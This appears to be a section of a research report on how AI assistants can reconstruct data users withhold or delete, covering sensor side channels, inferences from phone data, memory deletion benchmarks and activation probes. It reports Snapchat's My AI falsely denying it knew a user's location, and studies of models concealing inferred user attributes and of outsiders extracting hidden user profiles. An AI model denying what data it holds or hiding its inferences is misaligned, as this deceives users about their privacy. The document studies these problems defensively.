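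A phone's own loudspeaker shakes the sensors inside the same case, so their readings can reveal the speech it plays. *I Spy You* (2023) reported word accuracy of 53.3% to 59.9% for continuous speech, with vocabularies of 2,000 to 10,000 words. That system needed prior sensor recordings from the target phone. *From Profiling to Parameterization* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2026) removed this requirement by simulating how many different phones would turn ordinary speech recordings into accelerometer readings, then training a recogniser on the results.

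They then tested it on six real phones that had contributed no training data. With the phones on a desk at full volume, word accuracy averaged 46.3%, ranging from 24.2% on a Google Pixel 9 to 67.7% on a Mi 11 Youth. Accuracy was 41.5% when someone held the phone and 11.2% at half volume. The attack isn't designed for headphones or for calls through the earpiece.

A user who denies an assistant her microphone still keeps most of her own speech private, because a phone's motion sensors pick up little of it. On a speakerphone call, they pick up vibrations from the voice of the person at the other end, who had no say in her settings. Motion sensors in earphones are an exception. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) describes attacks that use them to recognise the wearer's own words from vibrations in the skull and ear canal.

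Motion readings can also reveal facts unrelated to sound. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* that software can infer people's gender and age from how they move. Their filter rewrites the readings before an app receives them. It reduced the success rate of such guesses to 50%, which is chance for a two-way guess about gender, while apps could still recognise activities such as walking as well as before.

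### Presence and posture without a camera

The household assistant receives only the volume of Wi-Fi traffic. The radio signal itself reveals much more, because a person moving through a room disturbs it. *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018) showed that a single smartphone outside a property could detect movement inside it, in tests at 11 offices and apartments. Even on the channel view, an assistant that began measuring these disturbances would be opening a new channel. But some devices already measure them, including those with Amazon's Omnisense.

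This kind of sensing is now an ordinary product. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs on more than 10 million routers. *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025), a survey, reports that a deployment of this size detected motion in homes with 92.6% accuracy and cut false alarms from 63.1% to 8.4%. Most of the researchers behind the system work for a company, Origin Research, so these aren't independent tests. According to the survey, a technical standard completed in 2025 should also bring motion sensing to mainstream routers. Motion sensing may still miss someone who is home but hardly moving, such as a person asleep on the sofa.

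*Seeing Through WiFi* (2026) describes the experiment most like withdrawing a camera. Software estimated people's postures from video, and researchers trained a model to predict those postures from Wi-Fi signals. After they removed the camera, the model still placed 85.96% and 94.27% of body joints within a standard tolerance on two test datasets. The household assistant could have learned from its own camera in the same way.

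Estimating people's poses from Wi-Fi signals is much easier in a familiar room. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026) reports an average error of 76.8 millimetres per joint for one person and 93.5 for several, about the width of a hand. On the same data, Hou and Ohtsuki (2026), in *RePos*, reached 86.9 millimetres. When they trained a model in three rooms and tested it in a fourth, the error was between 254 and 296 millimetres. That test used different data, so the change of room doesn't account for the whole difference. But they also found that a model trained to give people's exact positions gets sharply worse in a room it hasn't seen, because walls and furniture also affect the signal.

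Making the assistant discard what it learned from the user's own footage would give her real protection against posture estimates, but would do little to hide whether she is at home.

### What language models infer from a phone

The sensor methods needed purpose-built models and often careful measurements in advance, but a language model can draw conclusions from a calendar or a photograph without being trained specifically for that task. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested this on people's own phones in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*.

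In one study, 465 adults in the United States installed an app called Priva-See and gave it access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location. The app collected only ten photos and the current location, but up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. Two of Meta's openly available Llama models then searched this data for sensitive facts about each participant. A further step selected the five conclusions that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true, and the participant rated each one.

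Almost a quarter of the conclusions were about location, 17.4% about money, 8.5% about medical conditions and 2.6% about mental health. Some were close to what the participant had written. One person's calendar had an entry celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the model concluded that this person had ADHD. Others required a little general knowledge, as when the model inferred arthritis from a contact at a rheumatoid centre, and membership of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints from a term in the names of organisations in someone's contacts.

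Photos revealed more than they were meant to show. Screenshots contained bets, text messages and an insurance policy number. The app preferred photos with coordinates embedded in the file, and treated the place that appeared most often as the user's probable home. Someone who had denied an app her location but let it see her photos could therefore give away her address, much as Twitter users did to anyone running Creepy.

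The participants rated the conclusions as follows:

| Rating | Share of conclusions |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Radway and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which large data brokers were right about people's gender and age group only 24.4% of the time. The comparison favours Priva-See because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, whereas the models could choose which conclusions to draw. Also, 23.9% of the models' conclusions applied to "the user or someone close to them", which is easier to get right.

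The models date from 2024, and the researchers limited the computing time to about three minutes per person. They expect a large company to do better. Improvement is likely where a model reasoned badly, for example by misreading an acronym, but less likely where the phone didn't contain the answer. The most common mistake, at 33.3% of the inaccuracies, was a wrong assumption about income, such as supposing that someone in a rich neighbourhood must be rich. The sample included unusually many people on low incomes, which may have made this mistake more frequent.

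The researchers also asked people, before and after they used the app, how comfortable they would be giving a social media app each type of data. Comfort fell for all four types, most for photos and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. Afterwards, 52% said they would change how they granted permissions, 28% said they wouldn't, and thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing. These are stated intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern to please them.

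More surprisingly, people were at least somewhat comfortable with 66% of the accurate conclusions but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate conclusion made someone uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private. This fits the context view better than the information view, though everyone in the study had volunteered their data, so nobody was reacting to an assistant that had worked round a refusal.

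The study can't show how well a language model recovers something a user has withheld, because the app required every participant to grant at least part of every type of data. To measure recovery, researchers would have to hide one type, such as location, ask the model to infer it from only the others, and check its answer against the hidden data.

Some of the results hint that a model could infer where a person has lived from other data. The model's conclusions were most often accurate when its stated reasons mentioned the area codes of the user's contacts (62.3%) or calendar entries (59.3%). If most of a person's contacts share an area code, she has probably lived in that area, whether or not she allows access to her location. But these figures cover conclusions on every subject, not just location, and the reasons a model gives aren't always what produced its answer.

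### What makes reconstruction succeed

Using several signals for the same fact often helps. *Gyrophone* raised recognition of one person's spoken digits from 65% to 77% by combining readings from two phones, which together sampled the sound twice as often.

Adding sensors can also reduce accuracy. In *Less is More* (2026), researchers placed nine small Wi-Fi devices around a living room and used the 72 radio links between them to detect people. Accuracy fell as they added links. A link that crosses only an empty corner varies because of interference, whether or not anyone is in the room. Its readings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should leave the odds that someone is there unchanged, but they reduce accuracy when software treats them as evidence. The number of links affected the results 2.7 times as much as the choice of algorithm, so a developer may gain more by picking the right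 signals than by collecting every available one.

Regular habits help even more, because they narrow the possibilities before any reading arrives. The *PowerSpy* method suits people who follow a daily routine, since an attacker can measure their few usual routes in advance. Habit may be enough by itself. If the user takes the same road to work on nine days out of ten, an assistant that always guesses that road is right 90% of the time without any data from her phone, compared with 85% in the easiest *PowerSpy* test.

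But the assistant would be wrong on every unusual day, such as the morning she drives to a clinic or a job interview, and those may be the only journeys she wants to hide. A high average score can therefore exaggerate how much privacy she has lost, though even a much lower score can mean a serious loss if the correct guesses include the clinic. Accuracy on days that break the pattern is a better measure of whether reconstruction threatens her.

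Other people's data can also substitute for the user's own. Ji and colleagues needed no recordings from the phones they listened to, and *PowerSpy* suggested that a popular app could collect the power patterns of whole road networks from its users. Both are further examples of Barocas and Nissenbaum's tyranny of the minority.

Data from friends and relatives can reveal information about a user more directly. In the Priva-See study, the model inferred from a calendar entry about an ultrasound that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant. She could not have prevented this by refusing every permission on her own phone.

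### Confident mistakes

An assistant that reconstructs information will sometimes get it wrong, and language models can make its mistakes harder to notice. Ji and colleagues passed the rough text from their recogniser to a language model, which had no access to the sensor readings. Word accuracy rose from 38.1% to 46.3%, but the share of correct characters fell from 65.5% to 63.1%. The model had dropped fragments it couldn't interpret and rewritten the rest as coherent sentences. The transcripts still averaged about one error for every two words, but they read more like something a person had said.

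Priva-See likewise presented many of its conclusions as facts about the user, including some that participants rated extremely inaccurate. One person whose income it overestimated didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to believe the figure.

How much harm a mistake does depends on who acts on it. In the household example, all three readings appear on 3 of every 500 evenings when the house is empty. If the assistant uses them only to control the heating, it wastes a little gas on those evenings. If it answers her partner's question, it tells him that she is at home when she is out. A controlling partner might conclude that she is lying about where she is. The opposite mistake is worse in a fire, because the assistant could take a quiet house for an empty one and tell the fire brigade that nobody is inside.

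Switching off the camera also removes the assistant's best way of discovering that it is wrong. Suppose the user buys a dehumidifier that comes on by itself during half of all evenings. The meter now reads high on 60% of empty evenings instead of 20%, and on 90% of occupied evenings instead of 80%. A high reading therefore favours "at home" by only 1.5 to 1, down from 4 to 1. The three readings together give odds of 3 × 1.5 × 5 = 22.5 to 1, or 95.7%, and the number of empty evenings that look occupied rises from 3 in 500 to 9 in 500. Without the camera, the assistant could not check its estimates against the picture and correct its figures, so it would go on reporting 98.4%.

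## Deleted history that can be rebuilt from what remains

A user can withdraw an assistant's access to her stored conversations, just as she can to a camera, but the assistant has usually used a message by the time she deletes it. Suppose she tells the assistant in March that she has separated from her husband, then deletes that message in June. The assistant may have already copied the fact into a saved memory or a reply, such as one suggesting recipes "now that you're cooking for one". Her other messages may also imply it, such as a request for help moving into a one-bedroom flat while her husband stays in the house.

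The copies exist only because of the deleted message, so software can in principle trace them back to it. But the messages about the flat would exist even if she had never mentioned the separation.

### Copies and summaries

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows that information users tried to delete survived in three current assistants. ChatGPT repeated a fact in the exchange after the user had asked it to forget that fact. Copilot mentioned a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, because the original chat still contained it. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but other replies in the chat that depended on those prompts still indirectly revealed the information.

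Ohrimenko's solution is DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model. For each reply, DeLLM records which earlier messages were in the model's *context*, the text the model receives along with the new prompt. These records form a *provenance graph*, with an arrow from each message to every reply the model wrote with that message in its context.

In Ohrimenko's example, message 1 says that the user lives in Paris. The odd-numbered messages are the user's and the even-numbered ones are the model's replies:

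- Reply 2 had message 1 in its context.
- Reply 4 had messages 1 and 3.
- Reply 6 had only message 5.
- Reply 8 had messages 1 and 7.

Someone could work out the user's location from replies 4 and 8 even after messages 1 and 2 were gone. DeLLM therefore follows the arrows from message 1 and deletes messages 1, 2, 4 and 8. This group is the *dependence set* of message 1. For any message *m*, the set contains *m* and the dependence sets of all the replies that had *m* in their context:

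*Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context included m*

The definition is recursive, so it also covers copies of copies. If a model sees only the last five messages, it can no longer see message 1 when it writes reply 8. Reply 8 can still reveal Paris, because the model can see reply 4, which it wrote with message 1 in view.

When a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes any reply for which the model might have used it. If the model always saw the previous exchange, deleting one message would therefore delete everything after it. To prevent this, DeLLM shows the model at most five earlier messages, the ones closest in meaning to the new prompt. This lowered accuracy at recalling details of long conversations between people from 84% to 79% with one OpenAI model and from 76% to 69% with another. In a test with longer facts about fictional authors, accuracy rose, probably because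 the model had less irrelevant text to read.

Ohrimenko also tested deletion on 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts. The user asked the assistant to forget one fact, then asked about that fact and three others. Both systems with a memory had answered almost everything correctly beforehand. The ranges cover the two models:

| System | Correct about the forgotten fact | Correct about the other facts |
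|---|---|---|
| Model with no memory | 1–1.7% | not tested |
| Model with ordinary memory | 96–98.5% | 99.7–100% |
| DeLLM | 2.5% | 100% |

A cruder method is to delete every message that resembles the request. On 20 of these people, it matched DeLLM's deletion only when it removed so much that accuracy about the other facts fell to 25.8%. Simply asking a model to forget can backfire. In the test with fictional authors, one model with ordinary memory went from 89% to 95% correct on the facts it was supposed to forget. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the requests repeated the facts, which brought them closer to the later questions.

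A correct answer after deletion might be a guess, so *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) runs each test in two matched worlds. In one, the user tells an assistant a secret code, the assistant's memory system writes a summary, and the user deletes the original message. The other is identical except that the user never reveals the code. After the deletion, a single question recovered the code in 68% of cases in one set of 200 pairs and 64% in another. Assistants that had never received the code never produced it.

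The summary was a word-for-word copy, so the code survived. In a more informative second experiment, the memory held only the code's three parts (a region, a word and a number) in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three small language models still rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, they never produced the full code but usually revealed the other two parts.

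Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted everything derived from the original message. But Saleh and colleagues had recorded the source of every summary, and they warn that real systems may not keep such complete records. They also found that an assistant can restore a deleted fact to its own memory. In the first set of a follow-up test, one model recovered 76 codes. It could repeat 64 of them in a new session, and all 76 if it was allowed to save its answers.

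### Messages that imply the same fact

Tracking provenance doesn't help with the messages about the flat. In DeLLM's graph, arrows lead only to the model's replies, so following them never reaches another message the user wrote. Ohrimenko acknowledges this gap with the example of a user who says she lives in Paris and separately says she usually runs by the Seine. More careful records wouldn't close the gap, because the message about running doesn't come from the message about Paris, and the user may even have sent it first.

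*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 456 secrets planted in long invented conversations. Each secret has a *disclosure*, the message or messages that state it, and about eight *evidence* messages that support it without stating it. A *sufficient set* is a minimal group of evidence messages that together reveal the secret. No single evidence message is enough, but the average secret has almost 16 sufficient sets.

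To make the assistant forget a secret, it is necessary to delete the disclosure and at least one message from every sufficient set. If *D* is the disclosure and *X* is everything deleted, then:

*D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S*

A group of evidence messages that breaks every set is a *cut*. Suppose the user has deleted her message about the separation, but these remain:

- *E1*: she is moving into a one-bedroom flat in May.
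- *E2*: her husband is staying in the house.
- *E3*: her husband wants the house's broadband contract in his name from May, since only he will be using it.

If {E1, E2} and {E1, E3} are the only sets of evidence sufficient to infer that she is moving out, deleting E1 prevents that inference. The assistant can still know who will be in the house.

Suppose instead that E3 is a request to book an appointment with a law firm, and E4 is the firm's leaflet, which says it handles only divorces. The sets are {E1, E2} and {E3, E4}. They have no message in common, so the smallest cut has two messages, one from each set. Deleting E1 and E3 works, but deleting E1 and E2 leaves E3 and E4, which together still point to a divorce.

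A cleanup program made this kind of mistake in one of the study's cases. A user wanted the assistant to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. The secret depended on four links: the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and the husband's job. Two messages supported each link, so there were 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to reconstruct the secret, and deleting both messages for any one link would have ruled out all of them. The program looked at the 20 messages most similar to the request and deleted the two that supported a link. Those two supported different links, so each link still had at least one message and the secret could still be reconstructed.

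Zhang and colleagues measure recovery in two ways. *Native recovery* is how often the model answers correctly when the assistant searches its own memory as usual, which shows what the assistant is likely to reveal in ordinary use. *Residual recovery* is how often the same model answers correctly when the researchers give it all the surviving records that came from the disclosure or the evidence, which shows what someone could still recover from the assistant's memory.

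The simplest memory they tested stores and retrieves each message separately. These are its results across four models:

| Stage | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 91–95% | 100% |
| After deleting the disclosure | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| After a model picks ten more messages to delete | 8–11% | 41–46% |

By the last stage, a user who tested the assistant with ordinary questions would conclude that it had forgotten roughly 90% of the secrets, although over 40% could still be recovered from its memory. This test was more misleading for a memory that retrieves whole sessions. After the disclosure was deleted, native recovery was only 17–29%, but residual recovery was still 97–99%. Deleting ten more messages left residual recovery at 39–76% across all five memory designs.

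Ten deletions should have been enough, because no secret required deleting more than five messages. The main problem was that the model chose from 20 messages the assistant's search had returned for the deletion request, and these included only about half the evidence. Evidence about the officer's wife, for example, shares names with the request but little of its wording. In one configuration, deleting all 20 candidates instead of ten lowered residual recovery by 1.4 percentage points, while choosing ten from 60 candidates lowered it by 12.5 points.

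The 96–99% figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because the researchers deliberately gave every secret a trail of evidence. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) give a better idea of how often such evidence occurs when it isn't planted for each secret. They deleted 300 facts from invented user profiles and found that the remaining text revealed 18.3% of them. Real users' histories could reveal more or less.

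Pictures can reveal deleted facts too. One fictional user deleted a preference for diving in warm tropical water, along with the pictures labelled with it. A model inferred the preference from pictures kept for other reasons, including ones of a dive watch and a coral reef. The remaining pictures revealed 12.0% of all deleted facts, and almost half of those could not be recovered from the remaining text.

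Provenance tracking reduced the recovery of deleted facts but didn't eliminate it. When the system deleted the text but kept the pictures labelled with the fact, 48.7% of facts could be recovered from those pictures. Deleting those pictures too reduced recovery to 12.0%. Wang and Zhang then had a model inspect the remaining pictures for anything related to the deleted fact. This reduced recovery to 2.0%, but it meant removing 21% of the pictures the user had kept.

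### As if she had never said it

Deletion could be meant to leave the assistant as if the user had never told it about her separation, or to make it unable to work out that she has separated. Only the second aim requires dealing with the messages about the flat as well.

*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that deletes one employee's pay band. The band is still easy to infer from the employee's team and job title, from their level, or from their manager, who supervises only certain levels. One possible target is for the database to reveal no more about the pay band than could be inferred before the company stored it. A stricter target requires deleting more data, and the gaps can also be informative. If the system deletes the team and title only for people in the higher bands, anyone who notices the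 gap learns roughly what the employee earns. Similarly, a history with every mention of flats and lawyers missing might tell a suspicious reader a good deal.

Cryptographers' definitions of deletion mostly aim for the first result. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) proposed one in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. It requires that, after deletion, the company's stored data and everything other people have seen look almost as if the person had never used the service. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) call this *deletion-as-confidentiality* in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*. A public message board can't meet this definition, because other people will have read the person's posts.

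Cohen and colleagues therefore propose *deletion-as-control*. A company may use someone's data freely until that person asks the company to delete it. Afterwards, the company's stored data and behaviour must not depend on the deleted data, except through effects it has already had on other people. If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, his copy can stay. Both definitions cover all of a person's data, but the same idea can apply to a single message. Neither definition would then require the assistant to delete the messages about the flat, because they would be there even if the user had never sent the message about the separation.

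### "Stop using my history" and "forget this fact"

A user who says "stop using my history" names a source, which fits the channel view, but the channel has to include what the assistant derived from that history. If the switch only stopped new entries, the saved memory would remain and the request would achieve very little. With a complete provenance graph, the assistant could stop using the old messages and any replies and summaries based on them. It could still infer the separation from a new message or from her email, which she hasn't withdrawn.

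Deleting a single chat is a similar request. The chat might contain 40 facts, and the user hasn't said which ones she wants forgotten. An assistant can't work out which other data to exclude without knowing which fact it is meant to forget, so unless it asks her, the best it can do is probably to treat the deletion as a request about the chat as a source.

When she says "Forget that I've separated", she names the information, which supports the information view much more clearly than switching off a camera does. If the assistant deletes the message and its copies, then works out the separation from the flat and the law firm, it hasn't done what she asked. Even if it would have worked this out anyway, that is no excuse, because she didn't ask it to behave as if she had never told it.

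Yet deleting the evidence could hurt her, because she needs the moving date, the new address and the appointment with the lawyer. When a model chose the ten extra messages to delete in three of the MemCut memory systems, about 64% of its choices weren't evidence. The assistant could instead keep the messages and not draw the conclusion. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, accept either solution when a user asks an assistant to forget something it inferred. In one of their examples, the user wants the assistant to forget how long they have lived in their home. The assistant may delete the address and the date they moved in, or keep both and stop combining them.

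Current systems do badly even on simpler requests. Xie and colleagues tested 135 requests to forget on six memory systems, and on models that reread the whole conversation. No combination of system and model fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests. The standard was strict, since the assistant had to withstand several attempts to extract the fact and still remember unrelated ones. But many failures were basic. One system stored the request to forget as just another message, and another deleted a street address that nobody had asked it to remove. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on assistants with persistent memory and found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to forgetting it.

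Refraining from the inference also has a weakness, because the assistant needs some record of what it mustn't conclude. A note saying "don't infer that she has separated" would itself reveal the secret. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stores only a coded fingerprint of the deleted text, which doesn't reveal the secret to a reader. The filter stopped the assistant from saving the exact text again, but it can't recognise a paraphrase and doesn't affect information already in memory.

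On the context view, the right response depends on whom the user is worried about. If her mother sometimes borrows her tablet and asks the assistant questions, low native recovery may be enough protection. It isn't enough if she fears someone will obtain the whole memory through a data breach or a court order, because that person can search it in ways the assistant doesn't. And when she asks the assistant to help her prepare for the appointment with the divorce lawyer, she may not want it to forget at all.

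## What it costs an assistant to hold back

If an assistant keeps the messages about the flat, it is hard to guarantee that its language model won't conclude that the user has separated. The model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and produces its reply from them. Several studies have found that these activations can contain information about the user that the user never stated.

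### Estimates that form by themselves

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. They had language models play users with known attributes, then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict one attribute from the activations. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training. For these readings, the researchers had prompted the model with added words such as "I think the age of this user is". But a second set of probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's last message, before any such words, was still right 91% to 96% of the time.

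These scores don't prove that the model has formed its own estimate of the user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations. Without any access to the model, it was right about age 98% of the time, gender 92%, education 97% and socioeconomic status 96%. Role-played users tend to write in character, so a probe can succeed just by picking up their wording.

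Altering the activations gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues shifted them towards one value or its opposite, such as "adolescent" or "older adult", and asked 30 questions for each attribute. Another model correctly identified the direction of the shift from the answers in 93% to 100% of cases. When they asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights. After they shifted the activations towards low status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

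This shows that such an estimate would affect the answers, but the researchers had inserted it themselves. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, instead used hints in the conversation, such as slang or a question about playground games. They gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in these hints, then asked for five films. Hints associated with children or with Black users changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints associated with White users changed none. Where the hints had a strong effect, a bigger difference in the activations usually went with a bigger change in the films. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models first inferred who the user was, since a mention of playgrounds might lead directly to children's films, but the result is much the same for a user who wanted the hint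 to have no influence.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked three models multiple-choice questions about the users in about 27,000 real conversations and in prompts written to provoke harmful answers. They compressed the models' activations into 128 numbers and trained this summary so that a second copy of the model would give the same answers without seeing the conversation. In one Llama model, editing the summary changed 78% of the answers to the intended ones, compared with 13% for a random edit. When the researchers edited it to make the user's intentions look benign, the model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. The edits were imprecise and also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes.

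These were fairly small models, but there is similar evidence from a much larger one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system trained to put a model's activations into words. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The system's descriptions suggested that, well before it replied, the model had wrongly taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers traced the problem to faulty training data. The descriptions often get details wrong, so they are better for forming hypotheses than for confirming them.

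### Which of the five acts a system can stop

Yan and colleagues compared telling a model to ignore what it had noticed with removing the hint's signal from its activations. On one model, removal changed the recommendations up to nine times as much as the instruction did. On another, the instruction sometimes pushed the recommendations towards the stereotype. Removal lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by at most 2.8 percentage points. But it reduced the targeted content while leaving content linked to a second hint unchanged in only 3 of 18 settings. Yan and colleagues also didn't check whether a probe could still find the information afterwards, so they may have hidden it without removing it.

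Stopping a model from mentioning an estimate is easier, but achieves less. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to answer as if it knew the user's gender but never to reveal this. Models can behave a little like this without such training. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude who its user was, mostly through an email address and a short note. Claude's behaviour shifted slightly for well-known AI researchers. For example, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. Yet its written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. A developer who checked the reasoning for forbidden inferences would have missed nearly all of this.

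Other people may also work out an estimate that the assistant never states. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, describe an attack by an outsider who can only send the assistant ordinary requests. Suppose the outsider asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant leaves out places that mostly serve meat. The outsider then asks it to arrange catering. If it chooses vegetarian food, the user is probably vegetarian.

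Of the five acts, collecting is the easiest to stop. Keeping is also manageable, because a model's activations don't last as a record of the user unless the system writes something down. *DAIQ* (2025) warns that this can happen by accident, because other software may log a guess about someone that appears in a model's output and build a profile that the person can't inspect. A system can block explicit statements but not every hint, and it can reduce its use of an estimate but can't be sure of ending it.

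Nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will infer nothing from the data it is given. The dependable way to prevent such inferences is to keep the data from the model. One small program could read the bolt sensor and lock the door, and another could read the meter and schedule the washing, without either passing its readings to the model. The user would then lose any useful help the model could have given with those readings.

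### An assistant that denied knowing

If an assistant can't be sure it will make no estimate, it should at least not deny having the data. In April 2023, the messaging app Snapchat was rolling out a chatbot called My AI. Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location* that My AI told a user it didn't know where they were, then named the nearest McDonald's when asked. The reporters got similar answers themselves.

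Snap, Snapchat's owner, replied in *An Explainer* (2023) that My AI collected no new location data and could access a user's location only if the user had already given Snapchat permission. Users had to opt in to sharing a precise location, according to Snap's *Privacy by Product*. The chatbot received only the user's city and generalised distances to places, according to a Snap help page that Nerdschalk quoted. So My AI's denial was false, but on Snap's account it was using data that people had given the app, perhaps years earlier and for a different feature, rather than reconstructing anything.

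Some users said My AI knew their location even with their phone's location services off. One possible reason is delay, since Snap said My AI might take a while to register that someone had stopped sharing their location. The Washington Times (2023) noted that the company didn't say how long. Another possibility is that My AI used the general location that Snap infers from a user's IP address, according to a copy of its privacy policy at ConductAtlas. If so, it was doing what Facebook did to the Lundy plaintiffs. But Snap said the chatbot depended on permission, which makes delay the more likely explanation.

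My AI's mistake is an easy one for a language model to make. A model doesn't automatically have information about what the software around it supplies, and Chen and colleagues point out that models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable. Snap updated My AI to be clearer about when it had a location. The household assistant needs similar clarity. When the user asks, "Can you still tell whether I'm in?", the answer should come from a list of the connected signals and what each program does with them, because the model's description of itself may be wrong.

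### Silence, disclosure or a question

An assistant that could work out whether the user is at home might refrain without telling her, tell her what it can do, or ask whether she minds. Refraining silently reveals nothing and doesn't interrupt her. But she can't tell whether the assistant is holding back or silently using what it can work out, and she may never learn why she is paying to heat an empty house.

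An assistant should take some care when disclosing what it could infer, because it can describe the ability without using it. A partner who picks up the tablet won't learn whether the user is home from "The lock, meter and Wi-Fi could show me when you're in", but will from "you seem to be at home".

Chen and colleagues tested a fuller kind of disclosure with 19 people, who chatted with a model while a dashboard showed its estimates of them. Eight were surprised that it had any estimates or that they were so accurate, and five were uncomfortable seeing them. Even so, the participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to be able to change them (6.0). One said that if the estimates were always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Most of the participants were students and researchers, so other people might be less curious and more annoyed.

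The dashboard also let people catch mistakes. Across all turns, the estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. Three people noticed that they got fuller answers after setting their gender to male. Without the dashboard, they would have had no reason to suspect this.

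A company may still be reluctant to disclose so much, because people in Radway and colleagues' study became less comfortable sharing data after seeing what a model inferred from it.

The assistant can find out what the user meant only by asking permission. Asking takes some of her attention, and people who face too many questions may accept or refuse everything, as most did for the smart home in Wu and colleagues' survey. It would probably be enough to ask once, when she switches off the camera, if the heating should keep adjusting to whether anyone is in. A yes would cover only the heating, and the assistant should still answer truthfully if she asks about it months later. If she doesn't answer, it is safer to use the timetable, because she can turn the automatic heating back on more easily than she can make the assistant unlearn her habits.

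### What the user loses

There is little direct evidence about how much worse an assistant becomes when it holds back. When Li and colleagues tried several defences against their attack, those that only changed the assistant's replies still let the outsider recover a good deal of information. Stricter control over the information behind the replies worked better but made the assistant worse at personalised tasks. Ohrimenko limited how much of a conversation the model could see, which made it somewhat worse at recalling details.

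An assistant loses less by holding back when a task needs only part of the information. Li and colleagues cite a test in which an assistant stored summaries of key facts instead of users' own words. This made planted secrets 64% to 76% less likely to come out word for word, and kept nearly all the recall needed for personalisation. But Li and colleagues' own attack shows that the facts can still leak.

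For the household, the invented figures from the first table allow a rough calculation. Suppose again that someone is at home on 500 of 1,000 evenings and that the three readings are independent. The assistant could control the heating in several ways:

| Rule | Empty evenings heated, of 500 | Occupied evenings left cold, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable: heat every evening | 500 | 0 |
| Heat if the meter is high | 100 | 100 |
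| Heat if at least two of the three readings suggest someone is in | 44 | 95 |
| Heat unless all three suggest the house is empty | 228 | 10 |

The third rule amounts to heating whenever she is more likely than not to be at home. Compared with the timetable, it avoids heating an empty house on 456 evenings, so holding back wastes a lot of heating here. But the meter alone avoids 400 of those, with only five more cold evenings. Combining all three signals therefore adds fairly little for this purpose, even though it makes the assistant much surer about when she is in.

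A button marked "I'm out" might do better than any of them. If she forgets to press it on one empty evening in five, it wastes 100 evenings of heating, the same as the meter rule. It never leaves her cold, as long as she remembers to cancel it when she gets back. The assistant learns that she is out only when she chooses to tell it.

Holding back can improve the answers. If a chatbot hides direct flights to Hawaii from a user because it assumes she is poor, she would be better off if it made no assumption. Personalisation helps when the assistant's guess about the user is right and relevant to the request, but the assistant often can't tell whether it is.

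### Emergencies

The case for overriding a switch is strongest when someone could die if the assistant holds back. An iPhone, for example, can already use its location to help emergency services when someone calls them, even if the owner has turned Location Services off. This benefits the caller, who has just asked for help and may give a wrong address or be unable to give one. The phone's location could also be wrong, but a rough position is usually more useful than none.

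A smoke alarm going off at home justifies the same exception. The assistant could also ring the user's phone, which is less intrusive, but it shouldn't wait for an answer before calling the fire brigade. It should give the fire brigade the evidence ("power use is high, and the front door opened at six") as well as its estimate, in case the estimate is wrong.

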